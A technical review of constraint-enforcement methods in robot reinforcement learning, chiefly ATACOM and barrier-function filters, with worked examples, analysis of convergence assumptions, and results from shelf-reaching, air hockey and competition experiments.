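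Liu and colleagues tested both functions in a two-dimensional simulation with a circular obstacle. The robot set its velocity 100 times a second and earned more reward the closer it was to a target. They tried $\beta$ at 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 with each function (the linear one being $\alpha = \beta\mu$) and trained 25 policies per combination for a million steps each. They report no collisions with the obstacle in those 200 million training steps. The robot reached the target in time in every setting except the linear function with $\beta = 0.3$, where ATACOM slowed it too much. It earned more reward in settings where ATACOM altered its actions less.

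This is strong evidence that the mechanism works where its theory applies. But it was an easy test of long-term safety, because the obstacle was fixed and the robot could stop instantly, which made every safe state feasible.

The scaling slows the robot as much when it moves away from the boundary as when it approaches. A robot 0.1 units from the boundary that tries to leave at full speed starts at a speed of only 0.10 and needs 2.5 seconds to reach a distance of 1. Magliano and colleagues attribute slow learning under ATACOM to this effect. Their variant replaces $\alpha(\mu_i)$ with a large constant whenever the policy's action would not raise the corresponding constraint function, which switches that constraint off for the step. The robot in the example then leaves at almost full speed.

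The experiments compared the two versions on two simulated air hockey robots and a quadrotor, with 15 training runs each. The directional version learned faster and ended with better performance on all tasks. Its violations were comparable or lower, except early in training, when the robot moved more. It also worked better with small values of $\beta$, which create wide margins.

Magliano and colleagues argue that their change preserves ATACOM's guarantee because it alters only safe actions. With several constraints, this also requires that ATACOM never reverse the direction of an action. They say this holds in most scenarios, but it fails in a sharp corner. For example, a robot is deep in a corner where a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 37 degrees, and its policy outputs $(-1, 0.1)$, which points further in and slightly upwards. Because the output points away from the floor, the program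 switches the floor constraint off. The ceiling constraint then deflects the motion to about $(-0.59, -0.44)$, down into the floor. Under the original version, both constraints stay on and the robot slows to a halt.

### The convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues' main theorem concerns the size of the error $c$. It makes four assumptions about the problem:

- the states in question form a closed and bounded region that the robot cannot leave;
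- the constraint functions have continuous derivatives;
- at least one safe state exists;
- at every boundary point, the rows of $J_k G$ that belong to the active constraints are linearly independent (the *rank condition*).

It also requires that, at every point in a region $\Omega$ around the surface, some command within the motors' range solves the equation $\psi + J_u[a; w] = 0$. Every trajectory that starts in $\Omega$ then approaches the surface as time goes to infinity.

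The proof tracks $V = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c \rVert^2$, which is zero on the surface and positive elsewhere. Substituting the controller into $\dot V$ cancels the drift and the policy's output, which leaves

$$\dot V = -\lambda\, c^{\top} J_u J_u^{\dagger}\, c \;\le\; 0 .$$

Where the rows of $J_u$ are independent, $J_u J_u^{\dagger}$ is the identity matrix and the equation simplifies to $\dot c = -\lambda c$. Each error then decays exponentially at rate $\lambda$.

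The region $\Omega$ must exclude *singular* points, where a constraint is violated but the contraction term vanishes. Liu and colleagues give the example of $1 - s^2 \le 0$, which requires a robot moving along a line to stay at least one unit from the origin. At the origin, the derivative of the constraint is zero, so the controller has no direction in which to correct the violation. The theorem covers robots whose initial violation is smaller than the violation at the origin.

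The guarantee that the robot "approaches the surface" is about recovery. A robot that starts with its arm 5 cm inside a forbidden zone will get closer and closer to leaving it, and the total error will not grow along the way. But the violation has already happened, and the theorem does not limit how long recovery takes. That may be good enough for a limit on motor temperature, but it usually isn't for a collision.

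The theorem as worded covers only the approach to the surface, but its proof also shows that the surface is *invariant*, so a robot that starts on it stays on it. This invariance is ATACOM's trajectory-level guarantee. It holds because $c$ remains zero if it starts at zero and its rate of change stays zero.

A policy that draws a new random action at every step makes the motion discontinuous, which the theorem does not cover. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the robot as a system that switches to new dynamics with each action. Because the same $V$ shrinks under all these dynamics, the result still holds if the time between switches has a lower limit, as it does with a fixed control step. However, the theory assumes that ATACOM recalculates the command continuously between switches, whereas a real program holds it constant.

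### Testing the assumptions

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), which uses ATACOM to constrain the actions of large pretrained robot models, calls the assumptions mild, but only some of them are.

The engineer must know the robot's equations of motion, and the command must enter them linearly. Choosing suitable inputs can often make the equations linear in the command. A quadrotor's thrust grows roughly with the square of its rotor speed, but its acceleration is linear in thrust, so the engineer can use thrust as the input. A two-wheeled robot's velocity is likewise linear in its driving and turning speeds. Knowing the equations exactly is harder. For bounded disturbances, Liu and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that the constraint violation stays bounded, but not that it is zero.

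The need for differentiable constraints is rarely a problem either. The distance to the nearer of two obstacles has a kink where they are equally near, but giving each obstacle its own constraint avoids the kink. For complicated shapes, Liu and colleagues suggest smooth approximations such as neural networks. The guarantee then covers only the approximation, as in the example of the misplaced wall.

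The rank condition implies that there are never more active constraints than control inputs. A robot moving in a plane can satisfy it in a corner between two walls, but not at a point where three walls meet. Magliano and colleagues say that in many practical cases the requirement that a solution exist reduces to this limit on the number of active constraints. Staying within the limit is not sufficient, however. In a corridor exactly as wide as the robot, two walls are active and the robot has two inputs, but the rows for the walls are opposites and therefore dependent. The robot can drive safely along the corridor if both walls stand still, but no command can satisfy both equations if one wall moves inwards.

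The condition can also be stricter than safety requires. A two-wheeled robot driving parallel to a wall cannot change its distance from the wall at that instant, so the constraint's row is zero and the condition fails, even though the robot is in no danger. For a robot that controls its acceleration, however, a limit on position alone fails the condition everywhere, and this failure matters for the same reason as with the distance barrier.

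### Commands beyond the motors' range

Liu and colleagues warn that the rank condition does not guarantee a solution within the motors' limits. The conveyor belt example has one constraint and one input, which satisfy the rank condition, and the solution at the boundary is to drive backwards at 0.3 m/s. If the robot's top speed is 0.2 m/s, the belt carries it across the boundary at 0.1 m/s.

A robot without drift can always solve the equation by standing still, so the assumption is easy to meet for an arm modeled as velocity-controlled among fixed obstacles. Even then, the theorem has a gap, because it assumes only that some solution within the limits exists, while the proof uses the one the controller outputs, which no step of the algorithm keeps within the limits.

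Suppose a robot moving in a plane has a top speed of 1 along each axis and has almost reached an obstacle. The direction away from the obstacle is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The policy outputs $(1, -1)$, which is within the limits but points slightly into the obstacle. ATACOM removes the component pointing into the obstacle and sends $(1.12, -0.84)$, which runs exactly along the surface but exceeds the limit on the first axis. If the motor on that axis delivers its maximum, the robot moves at $(1, -0.84)$ and approaches the obstacle at a speed of 0.07. Dividing the whole command by 1.12 would have kept the robot safe. With drift, uniform scaling no longer works because it also shrinks the part of the command that compensates for the drift.

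The more general remedy is a constraint that accounts for the motors' limits. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for groups of robots that must not collide, in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*. They enlarge the safety radius around each obstacle by a fixed margin plus the stopping distance from the wall example, calculated from the closing speed. They report nearly perfect safety rates with up to 21 robots or obstacles. The small shortfall suggests that the extra margin does not satisfy every assumption, although they describe those assumptions as mild.

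### ATACOM and the barrier-function quadratic program

The two methods place closely related conditions on the robot. Setting $h = -k = \mu$ turns the slack's dynamics into $\dot h = \alpha(h)\,w$. If $w$ never drops below some negative limit, $h$ can fall no faster than a fixed multiple of $\alpha(h)$, which is a barrier condition. In the one-dimensional example, $w \ge -1$ for all actions between $-1$ and 1, so ATACOM's motion would pass a barrier filter with a constant of 1 at every distance.

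When choosing a command, the quadratic program leaves a permitted output unchanged, whereas ATACOM rescales every output. The table compares the two methods for the same robot.

| Distance to the boundary | Policy's output | Quadratic program, constant 1 | ATACOM, $\alpha = \mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
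| 0.1 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-0.10$ |

The two methods behave almost identically when the robot is close to the boundary and approaching it at full speed. But the quadratic program lets the robot creep forward at a permitted speed or retreat at once, while ATACOM slows both movements to a tenth of their speed.

Liu and colleagues compared the two on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. It had to follow a target along a figure of eight without hitting the walls. They limited its height and vertical speed together, and tied its permitted tilt to its distance from the side walls. They ran the quadratic program with two solvers, one of which lets the learning algorithm calculate how the corrected action depends on the proposed one. They trained each method in an ideal simulator and in one with random disturbances to the quadrotor's motion, and measured the final policy's reward, the share of training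 episodes without a violation, and the computing time per action.

They report that ATACOM was safer and more robust to the disturbances. They attribute this to ATACOM adjusting actions as the robot nears the boundary, whereas the quadratic program "only modifies the desired action after a violation occurs".

If "violation" means that the robot has crossed the safety limit, the explanation contradicts the barrier condition in the same paper. In the table above, the program halves the speed when the robot is still 0.5 units from the boundary. If "violation" means that the proposed action violates the barrier condition, the explanation is true, but the robot is normally still safe when this happens. A simplified version of the program in the paper omits the term $\alpha(h)$. Taken literally, this version would forbid any approach to the boundary from any distance, so it would intervene earlier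 than ATACOM. A similar claim in the 2022 paper about Dalal and colleagues' safety layer is more accurate, because that layer acts only when it predicts a violation at the next step.

A barrier filter intervenes earlier when its constant is smaller. If a robot is moving toward the boundary at speed 1, a filter with a constant of 1 starts to slow it one unit away, while a filter with a constant of 50 waits until it is 0.02 units away. ATACOM's $\beta$ has much the same effect. The quadrotor result may therefore reflect a barrier set to act late and ATACOM set to act early, rather than a general difference between the methods. Readers can't check this because the paper gives no settings for the experiment. A fair test would vary both constants and compare the methods at equal reward.

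Neither method had a safety guarantee in this test. Liu and colleagues say that designing a valid constraint for a quadrotor with limited thrust is challenging, and they do not show that theirs is valid.

ATACOM's advantage in computing time is less open to dispute. It needs a matrix decomposition and some multiplications, whereas a quadratic program usually needs an iterative solver. On the quadrotor, it saved about 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run, which Liu and colleagues call marginal. Guo and colleagues consider the solver a significant burden when many robots each need a solution at every step. ATACOM's explicit formula also makes it easy to calculate how a change in the policy's output changes the robot's command, which helps when learning a policy and its constraints together.

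The last difference arises when no command satisfies every constraint. A plain quadratic program then returns nothing, while ATACOM still returns a least-squares compromise. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the compromise can be unsafe. If two walls close in on a robot from opposite sides at 0.3 and 0.1 m/s, the compromise is to retreat from the faster wall at 0.1 m/s, which leaves both gaps shrinking at 0.2 m/s.

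Engineers can get something similar from a quadratic program by penalizing violations of the safety constraints instead of forbidding them. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) does this with variables that are also called slack variables, but these measure the permitted violation rather than the remaining margin. It keeps the motor limits strict because the motors cannot physically exceed them. If the penalties are badly chosen, the program may allow a large violation to follow the original command more closely.

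## Fixed obstacles, joint limits and surface constraints in practice

Fixed obstacles, joint limits and surfaces, the three kinds of constraint that ATACOM's authors named in 2021, suit per-step enforcement because they depend only on the robot. Each is a function $k(q)$ of the joint positions $q$, so it changes at the rate

$$\dot k = J_k(q)\,\dot q ,$$

where $J_k$ is again the matrix of partial derivatives. The rate is zero whenever the arm stands still, so an arm in a safe state can satisfy all of these constraints at once by not moving. A real arm needs time to stop, which weakens the guarantee for all three kinds, and each kind also has weaknesses of its own.

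### Distance to a fixed obstacle

An arm has no single position, so the engineer picks several points along it and gives each one a constraint:

$$k_i(q) = \delta_i - d\big(p_i(q)\big) \le 0 .$$

Here $p_i(q)$ is the location of point $i$, which the program calculates from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. The function $d$ gives the distance from that location to the nearest obstacle, and $\delta_i$ is the smallest distance allowed. A per-step method also needs the derivative, which follows from the chain rule:

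$$\nabla_q k_i = -\nabla d(p_i)\; \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial q} .$$

The first factor is the direction away from the obstacle, and the second is how far the point moves per radian of rotation at each joint.

These constraints protect the whole arm only if spheres of radius $\delta_i$ around the points cover it. Suppose the forearm is a cylinder with a radius of 6 cm, and the points lie on its axis 20 cm apart. Halfway between two points, the cylinder's surface is $\sqrt{10^2 + 6^2} \approx 11.7$ cm from each, so $\delta_i$ must be at least 11.7 cm. In a shelf compartment 30 cm high, this leaves the axis only 6.6 cm of vertical room. Placing the points 10 cm apart reduces the required radius to 7.8 cm and leaves 14.4 cm of room, but doubles the number of constraints.

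*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* covers critical parts of the robot's hull with spheres in this way and uses the distance constraints to make the output of vision-language-action models safe. These models are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot's state can change faster than such a model issues actions, so ATACOM has to run at a higher rate than the model. It calculates the constraints in parallel because there are many of them.

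### Learned distances for complex shapes

The distance to a sphere or a box is easy to calculate. Engineers often model more complicated obstacles as collections of these shapes, but the program then has to calculate the distance from each chosen point on the robot to every shape. For nine points on an arm and a shelf made of 200 spheres, that means 1,800 distances at every control step.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* uses a neural network instead. The network is a signed distance function, which returns a point's distance to the shelf, with a negative sign if the point is inside the shelf's material. Nine points need only nine evaluations, and the network also supplies the gradient $\nabla d$. Some networks of this type learn to reproduce the surface as closely as possible. This study's network, ReDSDF, also learns sensible distances further away,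 which ATACOM needs because it adjusts commands before the arm is close to the obstacle.

The guarantee covers only the network's approximation, so the engineer has to allow for the approximation error. If the network overestimates distances by up to 2 cm, every $\delta_i$ must be 2 cm larger. Testing the network at many points gives an estimate of its largest error, but the error may be larger between those points.

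### Reaching into a shelf

The same study tested learned distances on TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot had to move its hand to a target above a table or inside a shelf. Its controller set joint velocities 30 times a second under 34 constraints, which covered the ground, self-collisions, the joint limits, and nine points along the arm.

In simulation, the researchers compared ATACOM with unconstrained soft actor-critic and with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Learning the safety layer's constraint was very difficult, so they gave the layer the same constraint functions as ATACOM. They trained each method for 2 million steps with 25 random seeds and report that ATACOM performed better.

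They also applied ATACOM to the actions of a simple hand-written controller that always pulls the hand straight towards the target. This controller often got stuck because the joint limits and the shape of the shelf blocked the direct route. ATACOM can keep a robot from hitting a shelf board, but it doesn't plan a path around the board. The learned policy did better because training had rewarded it for reaching targets.

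The researchers then ran the policy on the physical robot, with ATACOM still active. Motion-capture cameras located two objects on a bookcase, and the robot had to reach them one after the other from a random starting pose. A reach succeeded if the hand stayed within 10 cm of the object for 2 seconds. In 25 trials, the robot succeeded on about 90% of its reaches for each object, usually in about 6.5 seconds, and had no collisions.

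Twenty-five trials without a collision cannot establish the study's claim that the policy is "100% safe". At 95% confidence, they rule out only collision rates above about 11% per trial. The study also states that safety requires a high-performance tracking controller and perfect perception.

### Holding a tool on a surface

A surface constraint is an equality. To hold a tool at the height of a table, the arm must satisfy

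$$l(q) = z(q) - z_{\text{table}} = 0 ,$$

where $z(q)$ is the tool's height. There is no margin to measure, so the constraint needs no slack variable. Liu and colleagues add it to ATACOM as an extra row in the matrix from the previous section:

$$J_u = \begin{bmatrix} J_k G & A(\mu) \\ J_l G & 0 \end{bmatrix} .$$

With $K$ inequalities and $L$ equalities, there are $K+L$ equations for $U+K$ unknowns, which leaves $U-L$ degrees of freedom. A seven-joint arm that keeps its tool at a fixed height therefore has six. The policy can move the tool across the table but cannot raise or lower it, so the robot does not try lifting or pressing during training.

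The method requires the rows of $J_l G$ to be linearly independent throughout the region where the robot works. An arm that hangs straight down and just touches the table with its tool violates this condition. In that pose, a small rotation of any joint barely changes the tool's height, so the program has no effective way to correct an error.

An equality also leaves no room for error. Every deviation is already a violation, so ATACOM's contraction term has to work continually.

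Curved surfaces cause a further problem for learning. Suppose a tool has to follow a ring, and a positive output moves it to the right. That is clockwise at the top of the ring and anticlockwise at the bottom, so the meaning of the output flips at the two sides. An engineer can fix this by making a positive output always mean clockwise. No such fix exists for a sphere because, by the hairy ball theorem, directions along the surface cannot be chosen continuously over the whole sphere. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of directions for equality constraints to future work.

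For their own air hockey arm, they use two inequalities that keep the mallet between a lower and an upper height. A narrow band behaves almost like an equality. Suppose the mallet is in the middle of a band that extends 2 cm above and below it, the policy commands its vertical speed directly, and $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$ with distances in metres. ATACOM then scales the vertical speed by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/0.02^2 + 1/0.02^2}} \approx 0.014 ,$$

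so a command to rise at 1 m/s moves the mallet at 1.4 cm/s. Its horizontal speed doesn't change. The band also tolerates small height errors, which an equality would count as violations.

### Limits on joint position and speed

For each joint $i$, the position limits are

$$q_i - q_i^{\max} \le 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i^{\min} - q_i \le 0 .$$

Joint limits are the simplest constraints on an arm. Each limit involves a single joint, sensors measure its position $q_i$ directly, and the derivatives of the upper and lower limit constraints with respect to $q_i$ are 1 and $-1$. The first joint of the air hockey arm, for example, can turn 170 degrees in either direction.

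If the action is a joint velocity, the program can enforce a speed limit by capping any command that exceeds it. If the action is an acceleration, the speed becomes part of the state, but the limit $\dot q_i - v_i^{\max} \le 0$ is still easy to enforce because the speed's rate of change is the commanded acceleration. A position limit is harder to enforce because the acceleration affects the position only through the speed, as with the distance barrier discussed earlier.

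### Rewriting a position constraint for acceleration commands

With acceleration commands, a limit on position alone fails ATACOM's rank condition. Liu and colleagues therefore replace $k(s) \le 0$ with

$$k^*(s, \dot s) = \zeta\big(k(s)\big) + \dot k(s) \le 0 ,$$

where $\zeta$ is any continuous increasing function that is zero at zero. They took the idea from work on control barrier functions. The simplest choice multiplies $k$ by a positive constant:

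$$\lambda\, k(s) + \dot k(s) \le 0 .$$

The robot may then approach the limit no faster than $\lambda$ times the remaining distance per second. The new constraint depends on speed, so its rate of change depends on acceleration, and ATACOM works as before.

For the robot braking towards a wall at 1.0 m, $k = x - 1$ and $\dot k = v$, and the rule becomes

$$\lambda (x - 1) + v \le 0 .$$

With $\lambda = 2$, this is the barrier $h = 2(1-x) - v$ from the discussion of filters. Here too, a robot at the edge of the permitted set must brake at $\lambda v$ or harder, which may exceed its limit of 2 m/s².

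Whether the rule rejects the state at 0.9 m and 1 m/s, from which a collision is unavoidable, depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, the left side is $10 \cdot (-0.1) + 1 = 0$, so the state passes. To keep satisfying the rule, the robot would have to brake at 10 m/s², which it can't do, so it hits the wall at 0.77 m/s, just as it did under the position check. With $\lambda = 2$, the left side is 0.8, so the rule rejects the state.

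| $\lambda$ (per second) | Highest permitted speed at 0.9 m (m/s) | Braking the rule requires at that speed (m/s²) | Highest speed at which 2 m/s² is always enough (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The largest sound value of $\lambda$ is the braking limit divided by the top speed, which is 2 for a robot that never exceeds 1 m/s. But the rule is then very cautious near the wall. At 0.9 m, it permits only 0.2 m/s, although the robot could still stop from 0.63 m/s. Moving from 10 cm to 1 cm from the wall takes at least 1.15 seconds under the rule, compared with 0.22 seconds for a robot that brakes as late as possible.

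The loss comes from making $\zeta$ a straight line, but $\zeta$ can also be a curve. For example, the rule can use $\lambda = 10$ for the last 2 cm, where the permitted speed is at most 0.2 m/s and the robot can brake hard enough. At distances $D$ beyond 2 cm, it can permit speeds up to $\sqrt{4D - 0.04}$, which requires braking at exactly 2 m/s². The two parts meet smoothly. At 10 cm from the wall, this rule permits 0.6 m/s, close to the feasible maximum, but it leaves no reserve if the brakes are weaker than expected.

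For an arm, $J_k$ also changes as the arm moves, and Liu and colleagues include a term for this in the drift. The same effect occurs when a robot drives at 1 m/s along the inside of a round wall with a 2 m radius. The robot must accelerate inwards at $v^2/r = 0.5$ m/s² to keep its distance from the wall, which leaves less acceleration for other manoeuvres.

An arm also has no fixed braking limit from which to calculate $\lambda$, because how quickly a point on it can slow down depends on the pose and on what the other joints are doing. A value of $\lambda$ that is sound in one pose may be too large in another.

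### Joint limits with bounded acceleration and jerk

Joint limits are a special case where exact calculation is practical, because each joint can have its own fixed limits. In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2020) limit the position, speed, acceleration and jerk of each joint. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk makes the robot vibrate and shortens the life of its joints.

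A jerk limit lengthens the stopping distance because braking takes time to build up, so a filter that ignored jerk would start braking too late. Suppose a joint turns at 1 rad/s and can decelerate at up to 10 rad/s². If it could brake fully at once, it would stop within 0.05 rad. With a jerk limit of 100 rad/s³, it needs 0.1 s to reach full braking and travels about 0.096 rad, nearly twice as far.

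At each decision step, Kiemel and Kröger's program calculates the range of accelerations $[a_{\min}, a_{\max}]$ that the joint can safely have at the next decision step. The policy outputs a number $m$ between $-1$ and 1, and the program maps it onto that range:

$$a_{t+1} = a_{\min} + \frac{1 + m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min}) .$$

As in ATACOM, every output gives a permitted command. But to aim for recursive feasibility, this method also excludes from the range any acceleration that would leave no valid choice at a later step.

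The program calculates $a_{\max}$ separately for each limit and uses the smallest result. For the upper position limit, it looks for the acceleration after which the hardest permitted braking brings the joint to rest exactly at the limit. If $p_0$ and $v_0$ are the current position and speed, and $T$ is the time at which the joint stops, the conditions are

$$v_0 + \int_0^{T} a(t)\,dt = 0, \qquad p_0 + v_0 T + \int_0^{T}\!\!\int_0^{t} a(t')\,dt'\,dt = p_{\max} .$$

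The policy can choose a new acceleration only at decision steps, and the acceleration changes linearly between them. The program therefore first finds the best moment to reach full braking as if it could act at any time, then moves that moment to the next decision step and solves the equations again. It also makes the joint arrive at the limit exactly on a decision step, which prevents oscillations there. The equations have closed-form solutions, and the calculation takes 0.11 milliseconds per joint.

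Reflexxes, an existing program for industrial robots, respects the same four limits but assumes it can adjust the acceleration continuously. Kiemel and Kröger show that it works well at 300 decisions a second but exceeds the position and speed limits at 10. Their own method works at any frequency because it accounts for the decision steps.

They tested it on a simulated KUKA iiwa, a seven-joint arm rewarded for moving all its joints as fast as possible. The best strategy is to swing each joint back and forth between its limits, so the task keeps the arm close to a violation. They compared the method with a hard penalty, which set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a limit, and a soft penalty, which began reducing the reward at half the limit. They evaluated each policy on 1,000 five-second trajectories and reported speeds and positions as fractions of their limits.

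| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Trajectories with a violation | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe range | 0.91 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Safe range | 0.88 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

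The arm used its full range of position and speed without exceeding either limit. At 240 decisions a second, it reached 99% of the highest average speed possible under the limits. The comparison with penalties somewhat favors the method, because a penalty near the limits directly conflicts with a task that rewards going there. The study doesn't compare the method with a barrier filter or ATACOM. It also doesn't formally prove that the ranges for the separate limits always overlap, although they did in all the trajectories tested.

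A second task suggests that more frequent decisions are not always better. The arm had to follow a path while keeping a ball near its starting position on a plate. It succeeded in 99.4% of attempts at 20 decisions a second, but only 0.5% at 240 and none at 2.5. Kiemel and Kröger explain that the arm's controller smooths out rapid changes and the ball reacts with a delay, so at high frequencies it is hard to tell which action caused a result. With Kiemel and Kröger's method, the engineer can choose the frequency that suits the task, whereas ATACOM needs a high frequency to keep violations small. The researchers transferred a ball-balancing policy to a real arm at 20 decisions a second.

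The method treats each joint separately, so it cannot prevent collisions, which depend on all the joints together. It also does not limit motor torque, because the torque a joint needs depends on how the others are moving. A follow-up, Kiemel and Kröger's *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021), adds torque limits and avoids collisions with fixed obstacles and other robots.

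### Learning on a real air hockey robot

The air hockey experiment by Liu and colleagues combined joint limits, fixed table edges and a height band for the mallet. Over 3,000 attempts in about 24 hours, a real KUKA arm's success rate rose from 12% to 71%.

The arm takes velocity commands, so Liu and colleagues could use position constraints without rewriting them. However, the arm's mass limits how quickly the motors can brake, and a steep slack function can reduce the commanded speed faster than that.

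Training from scratch would have taken more than 100 hours on the real robot, so the researchers began with a policy from simulation. Its value function, the network that predicts future reward, was very inaccurate at the real table, and relying on it would quickly have ruined the policy. They therefore ran the simulation policy for 100 attempts and retrained only the value function on the results. They then trained both the policy and the value function, but only between attempts, because play left no computing time for training. A second robot arm with a suction gripper put the puck back after each attempt.

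Every 500 attempts, they tested the policy on 100 shots from random puck positions. Its success rate rose from 12% to 71%. The 95% confidence interval for the 71% rate is roughly 61% to 79%, so chance cannot explain the rise. A conventional planning program scored on 30% of its shots. It hit the puck harder, at 1.23 m/s compared with 0.97 m/s for the learned policy, but only the learned policy adjusted to the uneven air flow that made the puck drift on one side of the table.

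The evidence for safety is less detailed. Liu and colleagues report that the largest violation during evaluation was close to zero, but they give no exact figure in the text. This covers the test shots, not the 3,000 training attempts, when random exploration would have tested the constraints harder. They describe ATACOM as the first approach able to improve a real robot's performance on this task "while ensuring safety at every timestep". The experiment shows that an arm can learn a fast task on real hardware for a whole day, which would be hard if it often hit the table. However, it was a single training run with no comparison to another safety method.

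In 2026, Magliano and colleagues still cite this experiment as the demonstration that ATACOM can improve a policy on a real robot. They warn that learning becomes harder when the robot has to estimate unknown constraints from data, because the approximation may restrict exploration further. This difficulty did not arise for the air hockey arm because its joint limits and the table's dimensions were known in advance.

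### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

A 2023 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS allowed a broader comparison. Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*. Teams could use any method to program the same type of arm to hit the puck, defend the goal, and move the puck into a good position for a shot. They developed their programs in an ideal simulator, but the organisers tested the programs in one with noise, disturbances and an inaccurate model of the arm.

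The arm had 35 constraints: 14 on joint positions, 14 on joint speeds, five on the mallet and two on the heights of the elbow and wrist. The mallet had to stay within 2 cm of the table's height. In each test episode, a program received three penalty points if the mallet left its permitted region, two if a joint exceeded its position limit and one if a joint exceeded its speed limit. It also received points if it took more than 20 milliseconds to calculate an action. Programs with more than 500 points in 1,000 episodes did not count as ready for a real robot.

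The table shows some of the results. The penalty is the total for each program's worst task.

| Entry | Main approach | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Optimal control with learned components | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Several learned skills | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 341.0 |
| SpaceR | One learned policy | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 221.0 |
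| Organisers' baseline | Planning and optimisation | 12.8% | 25.4% | 66.3% | 352.5 |
| Organisers' ATACOM baseline | Learning with ATACOM | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 33.0 |
| RL3_polimi | ATACOM and rule-based skills | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 920.0 |
| Kalash Jain | not described | 0.0% | 19.5% | 8.3% | 0.0 |

The ATACOM baseline received 33 penalty points, about a tenth as many as the winner. That total is equivalent to the mallet leaving its permitted region in 11 of 1,000 episodes. The organisers describe the baseline as the only entry that combined reasonable behaviour with few violations, but it scored far less often than the best teams. A low penalty alone does not indicate good play, since the one entry with no penalty points never scored a goal in the hitting task.

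Using ATACOM for part of a program did not make the whole program safe. RL3_polimi learned some skills with ATACOM and others by using an algorithm to tune the parameters of hand-structured rules. It received 1.5 penalty points for defending but 920 for hitting. The organisers blame the tuned rules, which worked poorly in situations that differed from those in training.

They draw a similar lesson about penalties in the reward. A policy trained with such penalties can respect the limits in familiar situations but "fail catastrophically" in unfamiliar ones. Teams that used more engineered components respected the constraints better. One such component calculates the joint angles for a desired mallet position, and another turns the policy's commands into smooth motions. Teams also found it hard to design rewards that balanced scoring against safety.

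The tournament organisers ranked safety above goals. Air-HocKIT outscored an opponent 57 to 2 in the first round but lost the match because it had 238.5 penalty points, over the limit of 135. A fault in the part of the program that chose between skills caused the penalties. After the team corrected it, Air-HocKIT beat the same opponent 94 to 1 with 12 penalty points. Enforcing constraints within each skill may therefore not be enough if another part of the program can override or misuse the skills.

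The organisers later ran the three best programs on real arms. All three performed considerably worse than in simulation, partly because about 40 milliseconds passed between measuring the state and carrying out the action. In that time, a mallet moving at 1 m/s travels 4 cm. Trajectories that were reasonable in simulation could become unsafe, so the organisers added another safety layer. Before each command, it checked whether the mallet would hit the table or its edges and whether the arm could reach the required speed and acceleration.

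The organisers also made the tool flexible, with a gas spring in the rod and a foam core in the mallet. If the surface constraint is slightly wrong, the foam compresses instead of the table being damaged. But the tool had a free-moving joint that let the mallet flip over if the arm lifted it. The safety layer adjusted each command to keep the mallet at table height and, after a flip, lifted the arm and restarted it from its initial pose. It could correct small height errors but not large vertical speeds, mainly because of the arm's physical limits.

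## Errors from sampling, tracking and inexact models

A robot can slightly violate even a well-designed constraint because its controller acts only at intervals, its motors follow commands imperfectly and its model is never exact. The usual safety proofs for ATACOM and barrier filters assume continuous control, but a digital controller holds each command until the next control step (a *zero-order hold*). The command satisfies the safety condition in the measured state but may violate it in the states the robot reaches before the next step.

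Under continuous control, the barrier filter that limits a robot's speed to $\alpha$ times its distance from the wall keeps the robot from reaching the wall. If the filter holds each command for an interval $\Delta t$, the robot can cover up to a fraction $\alpha\,\Delta t$ of the remaining distance in one step. At 50 steps a second and $\alpha = 2$, that fraction is 4%, and the robot still never reaches the wall. With $\alpha = 60$, the fraction is 120%, so a robot 1 cm from the wall is allowed to move at 0.6 m/s and can be 2 mm past the wall 20 ms later.

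The sampling interval therefore limits how late a filter may start to brake. In this example, $\alpha$ must not exceed $1/\Delta t$, or 50 per second. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) derives a similar upper limit for more complicated robots, along with a lower limit that comes from the barrier, and the engineer chooses a value between the two.

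### Drift from a circle

On a curved surface, errors arise even if every command is exactly tangential. Suppose a point has to stay on a circle with a radius of 1 m while moving at $v = 1$ m/s, with 50 control steps a second. In each step it travels 2 cm in a straight line, at right angles to the line from the centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, its distance $r$ from the centre grows according to

$$r_{n+1}^2 = r_n^2 + (v\,\Delta t)^2 .$$

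The first step ends 0.2 mm outside the circle. The second step is tangent to the slightly larger circle the point is now on, so the errors add up. After 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, the radius is $\sqrt{1 + 1000 \cdot 0.02^2} \approx 1.18$ m.

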